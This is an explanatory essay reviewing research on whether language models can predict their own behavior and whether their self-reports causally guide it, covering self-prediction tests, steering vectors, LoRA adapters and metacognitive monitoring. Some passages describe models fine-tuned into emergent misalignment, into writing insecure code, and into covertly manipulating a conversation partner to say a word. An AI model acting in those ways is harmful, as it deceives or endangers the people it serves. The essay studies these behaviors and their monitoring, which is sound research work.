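# Self-prediction and self-regulation in language models

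## Predicting one's own behavior and regulating it

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text should follow. Training on large amounts of writing gives it abilities, and further training gives it habits, such as refusing some requests or writing careful code. Researchers have found that models can often describe such habits correctly when asked, including habits nobody described to them, but disagree about how much a correct description proves.

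The stock example is an experiment that Betley and colleagues introduced in 2025 and that Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. The researchers train a model on choices between a gamble and a sure payment, such as a 50% chance of a large reward against a smaller guaranteed one. The right answer is always the gamble, but the training examples never label either option as risky or describe the model. Afterwards the researchers ask the model about itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" among the questions for such models. A model trained this way typically describes itself, correctly, as risk-seeking.

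The true answer shows at least that the training changed the model's self-report, meaning what the model says about its own behavior, traits or states when asked, as well as its choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the result requires privileged access, meaning information about the model that the model can use and an equally informed outsider cannot. Even if that is right, it leaves open whether the self-report, or whatever inside the model produces it, has any effect on the gambling. A model could describe itself accurately every time and still gamble exactly as it would if it could not describe itself at all.

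### What a model carries from one answer to the next

A model's abilities and habits are stored in its weights, numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer that used to multiply its input *x* by a weight matrix *W* now multiplies it by *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*, in the notation of Bozoukov and colleagues. Only the thin matrices *A* and *B* change during training. The rank *r* sets how thin they are, and α sets how strongly the addition counts. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix and a rank of 1, fine-tuning adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Some later arguments depend on how little has to change in a model before it both acts and describes itself differently.

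Activations are the numbers that each layer computes from the input text and passes on. Unlike the weights, they vary with the text. Researchers can both read and alter them. In activation steering, they add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations of a chosen layer while the model runs. A well-chosen vector can make the model more cautious or more willing to take risks for as long as it is being added, without changing the weights.

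A model's context window holds all the text it can draw on in a conversation, including instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier answers. What the model has already written is therefore part of the input to what it writes next. In a new conversation, it has only its weights and the new text.

If a model gambles five times and a researcher then asks, in the same conversation, what kind of chooser it is, the model can infer the answer from the transcript, as any reader could. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, avoid this by eliciting choices and reports in separate context windows, so that the model cannot infer its preferences from its previous answers. Any match between report and behavior must then come from the weights. The separation also means that what a model says in one conversation cannot influence a choice it makes in another.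 So if self-reports are related to behavior across separate sessions, the influence must come from an internal state that underlies the report and is active again when the model chooses.

### Forecasting and steering

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, such as choosing gambles over sure payments. Self-prediction is a self-report that forecasts what the model would do, which researchers score for accuracy. In self-regulation, a system uses a representation of itself to keep or change its behavior. Carver and Scheier (1998), in *Principles of Feedback Control*, describe the basic unit of such control as a loop with four parts: a sensor, a reference value, a comparator that checks the sensor's reading against the reference value, and an output.

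A thermometer only measures temperature, while a thermostat also compares the temperature with a setting and turns the furnace on or off. Both can use the same sensor. Indiana Public Media's *How Does A Thermostat Work?* explains that many household thermostats contain a kind of thermometer, a coil made of two metals. Someone who could see only the dial, and that its reading was always right, would not know whether it was connected to a furnace.

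Much of the evidence on self-report in language models is about whether the reports track behavior, not whether they help regulate it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models described themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them more harmful, and that their self-descriptions shifted back after further training had reversed the damage. The self-descriptions varied with the behavior, whatever the reason. The study recommends using them as an early warning, alongside direct tests of behavior, and they would be just as useful for this purpose if they had no effect on what the models did.

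### Two causal structures

Causal diagrams make the disagreement easier to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) sets out a convention in which an arrow from one factor to another means that changing the first can change the second when everything else in the diagram is held fixed.

In both structures, a disposition, here the taste for risk that fine-tuning instilled, causes the model to call itself risk-seeking and also causes it to gamble. The common-cause structure has no other causal links. In the steering structure, the report (or the internal state behind it) also influences the behavior. The disposition may still act on the behavior directly, since the steering structure requires only that some of the gambling depend on how the model represents itself.

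The word "causal" can hide this difference, because a report may have the right kind of cause without having any effect. Atkinson and colleagues require a self-report to be accurate and grounded, meaning that it arises from the process it describes. They count it as evidence for grounding if report and behavior share a proximal cause, such as a single stored preference that the model draws on for both. That standard suits their purpose of telling honest testimony from a lucky guess or a story made up afterwards. A model could fully meet it under the common-cause structure, where the report has no effect on the behavior.

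Behavior can also cause the report, as when a model reads its own earlier choices in the context window. Collecting the report and the behavior in separate sessions prevents this, but it does not distinguish the common-cause structure from the steering structure, because the report will match the behavior under either one.

### Observing an answer and forcing one

In a standard philosophical example, falling atmospheric pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings on storms, so the reading predicts storms without causing them. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, considers what would happen if someone set the needle according to the output of a randomizing device. The reading would then have no connection with the pressure and would no longer predict storms. Setting a factor from outside in this way, without changing its usual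 causes, is called an intervention. Randomized drug trials work on the same principle, because a coin flip, rather than the patient's education or insurance, determines who takes the drug.

An invented case shows how much observing a language model's answer can differ from setting it. Half of 200 copies of one model receive training toward risk. Each copy first says whether it is risky or safe, and then, in the same conversation, chooses between a gamble and a sure payment. Risk-trained copies say "risky" 90% of the time and gamble 90% of the time. The other copies do each 10% of the time. Among copies with the same training, the answer and the choice are independent, so those that say "risky" gamble no more often than those that say "safe". The expected counts are below.

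| | Says "risky", gambles | Says "risky", takes the payment | Says "safe", gambles | Says "safe", takes the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 risk-trained copies | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 other copies | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| All 200 | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

A researcher who sees only the answers and the choices will find that 82 of the 100 copies that answer "risky" gamble, compared with 18 of the 100 that answer "safe", so the self-report predicts the choice very well.

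Now the researcher intervenes. She writes the word "risky" into every conversation in the place where the copy's own answer would have stood, whatever that copy would have said. The training has not changed, so the risk-trained copies still gamble 90 times in 100 and the others 10 times in 100. That makes 100 gambles among 200 copies, or 50%. She repeats the exercise with "safe" and gets 50% again, which is also the rate with no interference at all. An answer that separated 82% from 18% when she observed it makes no difference when she sets it. (She should look at each half separately as well. An overall rate of 50% could conceal an arrow if forcing the answer raised gambling in one half and lowered it by as much in the other. Here the rates within each half don't move either.)

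In a different set of 200 copies, training still affects the answer, but the choice depends only on that answer: a copy gambles 82% of the time if it answered "risky" and 18% of the time if it answered "safe". The answers and choices match the table's bottom row exactly. But forcing every copy to answer "risky" now produces 164 gambles, and forcing "safe" produces 36. A single intervention therefore distinguishes the two populations, which no number of further observations of answers and choices could do.

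In the invented case, the researcher would not need to intervene if she knew which training each copy had received. Among the risk-trained copies, 81 of the 90 that say "risky" gamble, and so do 9 of the 10 that say "safe". The rate is 90% in both groups, so once she knows a copy's training, its answer does not help her predict its choice. The training is said to "screen off" the answer from the choice. Knowing the training may not be enough with real models, because the same fine-tuning may affect some copies more strongly than others. The most strongly affected copies would then say "risky" more often and also gamble more often, so answers and choices would still be correlated among copies with identical training, even if the answers had no effect on the choices.

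Interventions can also go wrong, and the two most common ways have close parallels in the philosophical literature. One is to change the report by changing its cause. If the researcher retrained the 100 risk-trained copies until they behaved like the rest, the number of copies saying "risky" and the number of gambles would both fall from 100 to 20. The change in reports would seem to have caused the change in behavior, when the retraining caused both. Woodward makes the same point about the barometer. An experimenter who changes its reading by changing the air pressure will also change the weather, and will learn nothing about whether barometers cause storms.

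The other mistake is to change the self-description with a method that also affects the behavior directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a drug that does nothing, but patients feel better because an experimenter gave it to them. An instruction such as "describe yourself as bold" may have the same problem. It changes the self-description, but it also puts the word "bold" in the context window, which could affect the model's gambling even if the model never described itself. A test of whether self-reports cause behavior is valid only if it avoids both mistakes.

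### Monitoring and control

Psychologists who study human memory faced a version of this problem decades earlier. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide the mind's work into an object level, which learns and remembers, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level's activity. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops an activity at the object level. They compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The two flows are logically independent, and one of their diagrams shows a "spylike mechanism" that has information about a system but no control over it.

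Earlier critics had dismissed people's reports about their own minds because they are often wrong. Nelson and Narens reply that a system may use even poor introspections as input when it alters its own behavior, a point that carries over well to language models. Their example is a student preparing for an exam. People spend longer on the items they expect to find hard, and Nelson and Narens hypothesize that the belief about difficulty affects the time spent. In one experiment, people who were told to study each item until they were sure of recalling it perfectly went on to recall 49%. If they stopped because they felt ready, as the theory has it, then a badly mistaken self-prediction was governing what they did. A self-report's influence on behavior therefore need not match its accuracy.

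*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the scheme to 20 language models. After answering each question, a model had to keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure was the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones, so a model that withdraws right and wrong answers at the same rate scores zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 39.4 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers and scored just below zero. Cacioli describes this pattern as consistent with monitoring without control. It is also consistent with no monitoring, because when a model keeps nearly every answer, its choices don't show whether it detected its errors.

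Another task let the models ask for a hint before answering, but halved the credit if they did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulating. That conclusion seems premature, because the model earned 91% of the available credit. Answering directly was therefore the better choice for most questions, and a model that regulated itself well would have behaved in much the same way.

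Scores like these come from observation, and they have the same limits as the 200 copies. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence for the two halves of the loop is unequal, since a model may represent how good its answer is without reliably acting on that information. Settling whether a model acts on such a signal requires intervening on the signal itself. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this for confidence and the decision to abstain in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

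The difference matters most when people describe models in the language of values. Someone who says that a model cares about honesty, or endorses the rules its developer wrote, usually means that the endorsement affects what the model does, not just that the model describes itself this way and the description fits. People do fail to live up to what they endorse, but most of us would hesitate to call something an endorsement if it would make no difference in any circumstances. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a similar requirement into belief. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) explain that on his account, beliefs are internal structures that have gained control over output because of what they indicate. Lockery and Stich doubt that this fully captures human belief, but their doubts don't make a state with no influence a better candidate for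 belief.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that a language model may keep making much the same choices after researchers steer it into calling itself a risk-taker. If a model's statements about honesty are only a side effect of the training that made it honest, it would be just as honest without them, and they would not keep it honest in a situation where the effects of that training failed.

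## The view that accurate self-reports show self-knowledge

On the most favorable view of accurate self-reports, language models have something like the privileged access people have to their own states, though few who hold this view claim that models are conscious. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to illustrate such access in people. A hungry person knows she is hungry without watching herself or asking anyone, while other people have to go by her face, her words or a medical test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, states the view as the hypothesis that, under the right questioning, a model can draw on internal variables that nobody could reliably recover from its behavior, and so can interpret itself better than others can.

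Accuracy alone does not establish such an advantage. GPT-4o can correctly say that OpenAI made it, probably because its training data or instructions contained the fact. Any capable model can say that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2025) gives both as examples of true answers that need no introspection. The paper's test, first published in October 2024, compares a model with another that has learned from the same evidence. Much of the later work on self-knowledge in models builds on this test.

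### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

The researchers test a model by asking hypothetical questions about its own responses. Suppose a model asked to complete the text "Near the summits of Mount" would write "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers show it the same text and ask what the second character of its response would be. The correct answer is "u". They ask about a property of the response because a model asked only what it would say could ignore the hypothetical and respond to the original text. They also ask whether a number the model would give is even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers check the prediction by giving it the original prompt.

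Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 hypothetical questions paired with the correct answers, then tested it on datasets left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

That improvement could be ordinary learning, since thirty thousand examples of a model's behavior will contain many regularities that an outsider could learn too. So the researchers trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number and mix of examples. Meta's Llama 3 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior with 31.8% accuracy after training on the same facts. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%.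 A difference in general ability cannot explain both results, because it would have favored the same model each time.

A shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers varied the amount of training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The argument for privileged access is that, since both models learned from the same evidence, the one that predicted better must have used something the evidence did not contain. The advantage was not universal, though, since GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than other models did.

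Binder and colleagues also tested whether models could predict how often they would give each answer. If a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. The training examples gave only the most likely answer to each prompt, not these proportions. Yet training on its own behavior cut Llama's average error on one such task from 23.0 to 8.7, while an outsider's error was 21.3. Llama's gains on other properties were smaller, and GPT-4o's were more consistent.

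Another experiment tested whether the model's predictions would change when its behavior did. The researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 examples of how Claude 3.5 Sonnet responds to ordinary prompts, none of which contained a hypothetical question. GPT-4o then responded differently to many prompts outside the examples too, and on those its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%. The difference was clearest on questions with only two possible answers. When asked whether its choice would fit a given ethical stance, the model gave the newly correct answer 76% of the time and the outdated one 24%. If it had been relying on a description of itself memorized in the first round of training, it would have given the outdated answer.

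### What the advantage consists of

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, computing what they would write in response to the prompt without writing it down, then working out the requested property. A person can similarly find out whether she would laugh at a joke by hearing it. Self-simulation would explain why the predictions followed the changed behavior, since the model would use that new behavior to make them. It would also explain some failures, such as the models' poor performance when asked to name the main character in a story they would write, which would take a very long simulation. The training also did not bring consistent gains on tests less similar to the training tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

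Other researchers attribute a model's advantage in predicting itself to similarity. Models predict one another better the more alike they are, and each model is most like itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that these researchers found no additional benefit from being the same model. The paper still concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others, because each has access to the abstractions it has learned. It says the results do not show any explicit awareness of how the model processes information.

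*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found support for both positions. In one of its tasks, models learned to describe which inputs activate an internal feature. A model explained its own features better than other models did, including more capable ones, but explanations were also better when the explainer was more similar to the model it was explaining.

The similarity explanation seems to weaken the view less than the explanation's proponents suggest. An exact copy of Llama would presumably predict Llama as well as Llama does, and by the same means. But Llama would still predict itself better than any outsider that is not nearly a copy, including all the people who might want to question it. The explanation does count against the idea that a model has a special faculty for examining itself, since the ordinary machinery for answering prompts might be enough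 to predict its own behavior.

Later attempts to find an advantage have had mixed results, as *Agentic Large Language Models* also concludes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict whether editing a prompt would change their behavior, but each model's outside predictor did equally well. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models' reports about themselves predicted their behavior no better than the models' descriptions of AI agents in general.

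*Introspective Coupling* (2026) is more encouraging, and suggests that how a model learns to explain itself matters a great deal. The study trained a model to explain its answers while its behavior was changing, and varied the share of training explanations that fitted its current behavior. When that share was at least 70%, the model's explanations came to fit its current behavior better than its original behavior. At 60% or below, they fitted neither. The exact threshold may differ for other models, since it comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions with planted hints.

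### Reporting the reasons for a choice

A model that can predict which of two apartments it would pick may have no information about why. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made this criticism of self-prediction in *Self-Interpretability*, and tested whether models could report the factors behind their decisions and how much each one counted.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condos. The options in each case differed on five attributes, such as square footage and ceiling height. For every decision-maker the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, and gave each option the score

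score = ω₁*o*₁ + ω₂*o*₂ + … + ω₅*o*₅,

where *o*₁ to *o*₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale and ω₁ to ω₅ are the weights. The decision-maker always took the option with the higher score. To take an invented case with only two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of +80 and square footage −40. A tall, large condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 32 = 40. A lower, much smaller one with values of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28. Macbeth takes the first condo for its ceilings, despite disliking its size.

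The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 5,000 such choices, 50 for each decision-maker, without showing either model the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used a standard statistical method to estimate the weights the models were using. These correlated closely with the intended weights, at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate context windows, the researchers asked each model to imagine making the decision and report how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini.

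The models could not have got those answers from common sense. Most people like high ceilings, but the random draw was as likely to give Macbeth a taste for low ones. Fine-tuning had not instilled the weights perfectly, however, so a model might have kept some of its conventional preferences and guessed those correctly. The researchers therefore put the same questions to the original models, which had never seen the choices. Their answers correlated at only .10 and −.01 with the weights the fine-tuned models actually used, so conventional preferences explain very little of the accuracy.

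The reports were still far from exact. A correlation of .54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the real ones. When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, the correlations rose to .74 and .75, close to the highest found in people, about .80. The same training also improved reports about decisions that fine-tuning had not shaped, from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o mini. This is some of the best evidence for the self-knowledge view, because a model that had only memorized the instilled weights would not have improved its reports about those decisions.

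It is less clear that the knowledge is about the model. The model was trained on examples that paired an instruction to imagine being Macbeth with the choice it would make, so it may have learned facts about a fictional condo buyer that it could use both to choose and to report. Plunkett and colleagues are agnostic about whether the models introspect. They allow that training a model to use certain weights in its choices may also have trained it to report them.

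### Models without special training

Fine-tuning may have given the models in these experiments an ability to describe themselves that they would otherwise lack. If so, the results provide little evidence about the models people normally use. Two studies from early 2026 tested models without training them to report on themselves.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions and explain them, for example to say whether a patient described in a few lines had heart disease. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would say about a similar patient. It guessed once without having seen the explanation and once with it. If explanations reveal how a model decides, they should make the guesses more accurate. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of what was possible:

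gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model.

A sensible explanation from any model might help a predictor. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This reduced the gain in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to privileged self-knowledge. Some of it could come from the written reasoning that many of these models produce before answering, but the Gemma 3 models' own explanations also helped more than the replacements, and those models produce no such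 reasoning.

The advantage is consistent but small. Explanations from another model gave predictors almost nine-tenths as much help as the GPT-5 models' own explanations, and about 95% as much for Gemma 3. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

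Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues introduced Introspect-Bench, a set of four tests, in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026). They define introspection as computing some function of one's own policy, π, which gives the probability of each possible next word in a given context. In one test, a model predicts the word it will write at a certain position in its answer. In another, it predicts how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. In the other two, the model works backward from its own writing to identify which of several similar questions led it to write a given text, or to recover a secret word from clues it wrote in another session. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and chance alone would produce so large a difference about 2% of the time (p = 0.021).

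Some of the tests need less self-knowledge than others. A model can predict the first word of its answer just by starting to answer, a shortcut that Binder and colleagues designed their questions to avoid. Nearly every model scored above 90% on the secret-word test, so it hardly separates good self-predictors from bad ones. On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of the verdicts it would reach after reasoning were much closer to those verdicts than its immediate verdicts were. But when the researchers looked inside a different model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking it to predict itself spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. They conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of the problem. If so, a model may predict its considered verdict partly by considering the dilemma more carefully, without using any knowledge of itself.

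Both studies also gave the outside models a harder task than Binder and colleagues did. The other models in Introspect-Bench had no training on the behavior they were predicting. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the substitute explanations came from models explaining their own answers, which happened to match the target model's. An outside model trained on thousands of the target model's decisions might have done as well as the model itself. Still, the two studies show that models' self-reports contain something specific to the model, even without training in self-prediction.

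### Access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even a clear case of privileged access would not be enough for introspection in a strong sense, which also requires second-order computation. By their definition, a report shows privileged access if it depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. It involves second-order computation if it comes from a state that represents something about another of the model's states, such as "my answer was produced by guessing".

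The second condition is needed because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. When a model judges whether a film review is positive, its answer comes from its activations, and nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues draw a comparison with ordinary computer programs, which use values in memory, and reflective programs, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be highly reliable and would depend on internal states that no outsider could infer from the input, but a simple trigger would produce them.

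By this standard, self-prediction meets the access condition but not the other. A model that simulates its response and reads off the second character has only done the original task plus one more step. Plunkett and colleagues' experiment also controls well for access, although the weights are hidden only from someone who sees a single conversation. Anyone who can collect enough of the model's choices can estimate them, as the researchers did. It remains unclear whether the reports come from monitoring a decision or from looking up a stored fact. Singh and colleagues discuss both of these studies. The other two verdicts in the table come from applying their conditions to the study designs.

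| Study | What the self-report had to beat | Privileged access | Second-order computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A model trained on the same examples | Met | Not required, since self-simulation would be enough |
| Plunkett and colleagues | The original models, which had not seen the choices | Met, unless the observer can sample many choices | Open |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explanations by other models that gave the same answer | Suggested | Not tested |
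| Naphade and colleagues | Predictions by models with no training on the target | Suggested | Not required |

A similar conclusion applies to models that explain their internal features better than outsiders do. Singh and colleagues attribute that advantage to architecture, because a model already works in its own internal format and an outsider has to translate. In other experiments, researchers inject a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices, which guarantees access but again leaves open whether the second condition is met.

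It is possible to accept a less demanding standard. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers think people know their own minds by inference, much as they know other people's, and a model could meet that description more easily. The researchers they criticize mostly define introspection by what a model can do, and that definition is enough for many practical purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a model will give dangerous advice needs a correct prediction and has little reason to care whether a second-order state produced it.

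The condition matters more for self-regulation, because Singh and colleagues would count a model's use of an internal state as one kind of stronger evidence. They point out that a coil of two metals bends reliably with temperature, but calling the coil a representation adds little unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. Likewise, a state that represents a model's own processing should inform what the model does next, for example by making it hedge an uncertain answer.

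None of the studies that support the self-knowledge view tests whether a model uses its self-reports to guide its behavior. Privileged access does not guarantee such use, since even a privileged report is an output that need not affect what the model does. Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by retraining it on another model's responses, and found that its self-predictions changed accordingly. They did not test whether changing the predictions would change the behavior. Mayne and colleagues did replace models' explanations, but they showed the replacements only to the predictors, not to the models whose decisions were being predicted.

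*Introspective Coupling* came closer to testing whether a model's explanations of itself influence its behavior. When the training included too many wrong explanations, the model's explanations stopped matching its behavior, but its behavior stayed about as close to the original model's as before. However, the training also separately pressured the model to keep behaving like the original, which could have canceled any influence the explanations had. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report their decision weights, but only the correct ones. If they had taken a model whose condo choices for Macbeth favored high ceilings and trained it to say that he prefers low ones, they could have checked whether its choices changed.

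## The view that reports and behavior share a cause

On the common-cause view, fine-tuning makes one change inside a risk-trained model, and that change affects every answer in which risk matters, whether the model is choosing between two payments or describing its own character. The description is accurate because it has the same source as the choice, and the model doesn't have to examine that source to produce it. The view therefore needs no separate explanation for the models' accurate self-reports, even though nobody trained them to describe themselves.

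### How one change can affect two kinds of answer

Wang and colleagues developed this account in detail by examining what fine-tuning had added to Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model. They trained a low-rank adapter on a single layer and gave the model two texts: a question from the training set and a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. For each of the last 20 tokens (words or parts of words) in each text, they recorded the list of numbers that the adapter added to the layer's output. They then calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of these 40 lists, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposites. Nearly all of the 780 similarities were close to 1 or −1.

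The adapter pushed the model's activations along the same line whether the text was about a choice or a naval campaign, although its rank of 64 meant it could have added something quite different at every word. In effect, fine-tuning had produced a steering vector. Wang and colleagues then trained a steering vector directly on the risky choices, without an adapter. This vector produced accurate self-reports at least as often as the adapters did.

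Some simplified arithmetic shows how a fixed vector can change what a model says about itself. At the end of its computation, a model gives each possible next word a score by multiplying its final activations, *h*, by a list of numbers for that word, *u*. If the only possible answers are "risky" and "safe", then

P("risky") = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = (*u*_risky − *u*_safe) · *h*.

Adding a vector *v* to *h* changes *d* by (*u*_risky − *u*_safe) · *v*, whatever the question was. Suppose *d* starts at −1, so the model answers "risky" 27% of the time. A vector that raises *d* by 3 increases that to 88%. The vector makes the word "risky" more likely without the model using any information about itself.

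In the experiments, the vector enters partway through the model, and later layers transform it, so the formula covers only its direct effect. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of that effect. They took the vector from a model trained to play safe and compared it with the words in the model's vocabulary. The ten closest words included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for reducing.

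A choice takes more work, because the model must first identify which option, A or B, is the gamble. Wang and colleagues propose what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis" about how this works, in which the original model already has a general representation of risk that many of its circuits use. Training on choices, they suggest, pushes the model toward this representation because doing so produces the right choices. Any circuit that uses the same representation to describe someone's attitude to risk would then give a different answer too.

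Two of their other tasks support this account because they don't ask the model about itself. In one, a model learns the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities and can then name the city. In the other, it learns the outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3*x* + 2, and can then describe the function in words. Steering vectors worked about as well as adapters on these tasks too. Few people would say that a model introspects when it describes a function, so a model may not need to introspect to call itself risk-seeking either.

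One result fits the hypothesis less well. If training finds a representation that the model already has, the vector it produces for a codename should resemble the difference between the model's activations for the real city or function and its activations for the codename. The two had very little in common, and retraining from a different random start produced a different vector. Many directions may have much the same effect, in which case a concept's representation is less well defined than the hypothesis suggests.

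*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets the steering-vector result the opposite way, as a sign that models' awareness of their tendencies comes partly from an introspective mechanism. Singh and colleagues would ask what "introspective" adds if the circuit that produces the report works like the circuits that produce ordinary answers. Both readings are compatible with reports and behavior sharing a cause.

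### The smallest adapter that works

Bozoukov and colleagues tested how little fine-tuning was enough to produce accurate self-descriptions. They used three tasks from Betley and colleagues' original study: choosing between gambles and sure payments, writing code with security flaws, and playing a word game called Make Me Say. In the game, the model tries to get its conversation partner to say a particular word, either "ring" or "spring", without saying it or letting the partner guess what it is.

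For each task they trained an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, on one layer. At that rank, the matrices *A* and *B* in the adapter formula shrink to single lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and the layer's output becomes

*Wx* + α(*a* · *x*)*b*.

Here *Wx* is what the layer computed before fine-tuning, and *a* · *x* is a single number that depends on the input. The adapter can therefore only add a positive or negative multiple of *b*. Wang and colleagues found that their larger adapter behaved almost like a steering vector, and a rank-1 adapter can hardly behave any other way because of its form. If a rank-1 adapter changes both how a model acts and how the model describes itself, both changes must start from *b*.

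After training, Bozoukov and colleagues asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and "Which word do you want the user to say?" They measured the share of answers that showed awareness of the trained behavior. They repeated the test with a much larger adapter that covered every layer, and with two kinds of steering vector. They derived one kind from the main direction of the changes that the rank-1 adapter made to the model's activations, and trained the other directly.

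| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter, best single layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Larger adapter, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Vector taken from the rank-1 adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The smallest adapter did as well as the large one except in the word game, where it did somewhat worse. A single vector recovered nearly all of the smallest adapter's effect. The tables give no scores for the original models, so the results lack a baseline. In one of the word game's questions, random guessing would pick the right word from the list of ten only 10% of the time.

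The researchers also checked whether the tasks shared a "self-awareness" direction. They trained copies of one model on risky choices and on insecure code, and the resulting vectors had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Removing the part of a risk vector that pointed along a code vector left at least 92% of answers self-aware. Using a vector from one task on the other's questions produced self-aware answers only 10% to 22% of the time.

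This counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general capacity for self-knowledge, because such a switch should look similar in every task. But a general capacity could still exist. The original model might already have a mechanism that describes whatever tendencies the model has, so that fine-tuning only has to supply a new tendency. The vectors for risk and for bad code would then be just as different. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may be adopting "self-aware personas" that depend on the context, which fits their results but isn't established by them.

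### What the experiments measured of behavior

This evidence has a larger gap. Bozoukov and colleagues write that a single steering vector can recover the full behavioral effect of fine-tuning, but every score in their tables is for self-descriptions. They do not report how often the models gambled, how secure their code was or whether they won the word game. The paper shows that training a model to act a certain way changes how it describes itself, and that a vector can produce the same descriptions. It does not show that the same vector also produces the behavior, which the common-cause view requires.

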